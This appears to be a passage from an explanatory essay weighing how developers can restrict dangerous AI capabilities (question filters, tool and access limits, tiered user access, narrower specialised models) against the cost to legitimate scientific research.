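Filters on questions and answers do the least damage to a model's abilities, because they leave its weights alone. But they obstruct some legitimate research. For example, a filter that blocks recipes for toxic molecules will also block some questions from toxicologists. Bogen and colleagues add that open weights can't include such filters, so anyone who builds a product on the weights has to supply new ones.

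Developers can also restrict what a model sees and which tools it can use, for example by cutting off web search or uploaded files. This keeps out new evidence, but a model that can't read this year's papers or examine new measurements can only rework what it already knows, so it can't do much of what a scientist would want help with. Barez and colleagues suggest giving different users different access, so that security professionals could ask about vulnerabilities but the public couldn't. That would preserve more of the scientific value, but it requires telling the two groups apart, and Roger considers it very difficult to judge whether a user's intentions are legitimate.

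The remaining option is to build narrower systems. Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They compare this expectation to what the computer scientist Ed Felten calls the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. A toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast. Nobody has a reliable way to block one harmful use of a computer while leaving its other uses intact.

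An AI system can fall between a single-purpose tool and a fully general one. Roger proposes training a basic model without specialised knowledge and then adding only what each job requires. A model for vaccine research, for example, could do without knowledge of hacking. This approach would hinder research that combines fields. Astronomers learned what stars are made of by comparing starlight with the light of heated elements in a laboratory, and a model that knew only astronomy or only chemistry could not have made that comparison.
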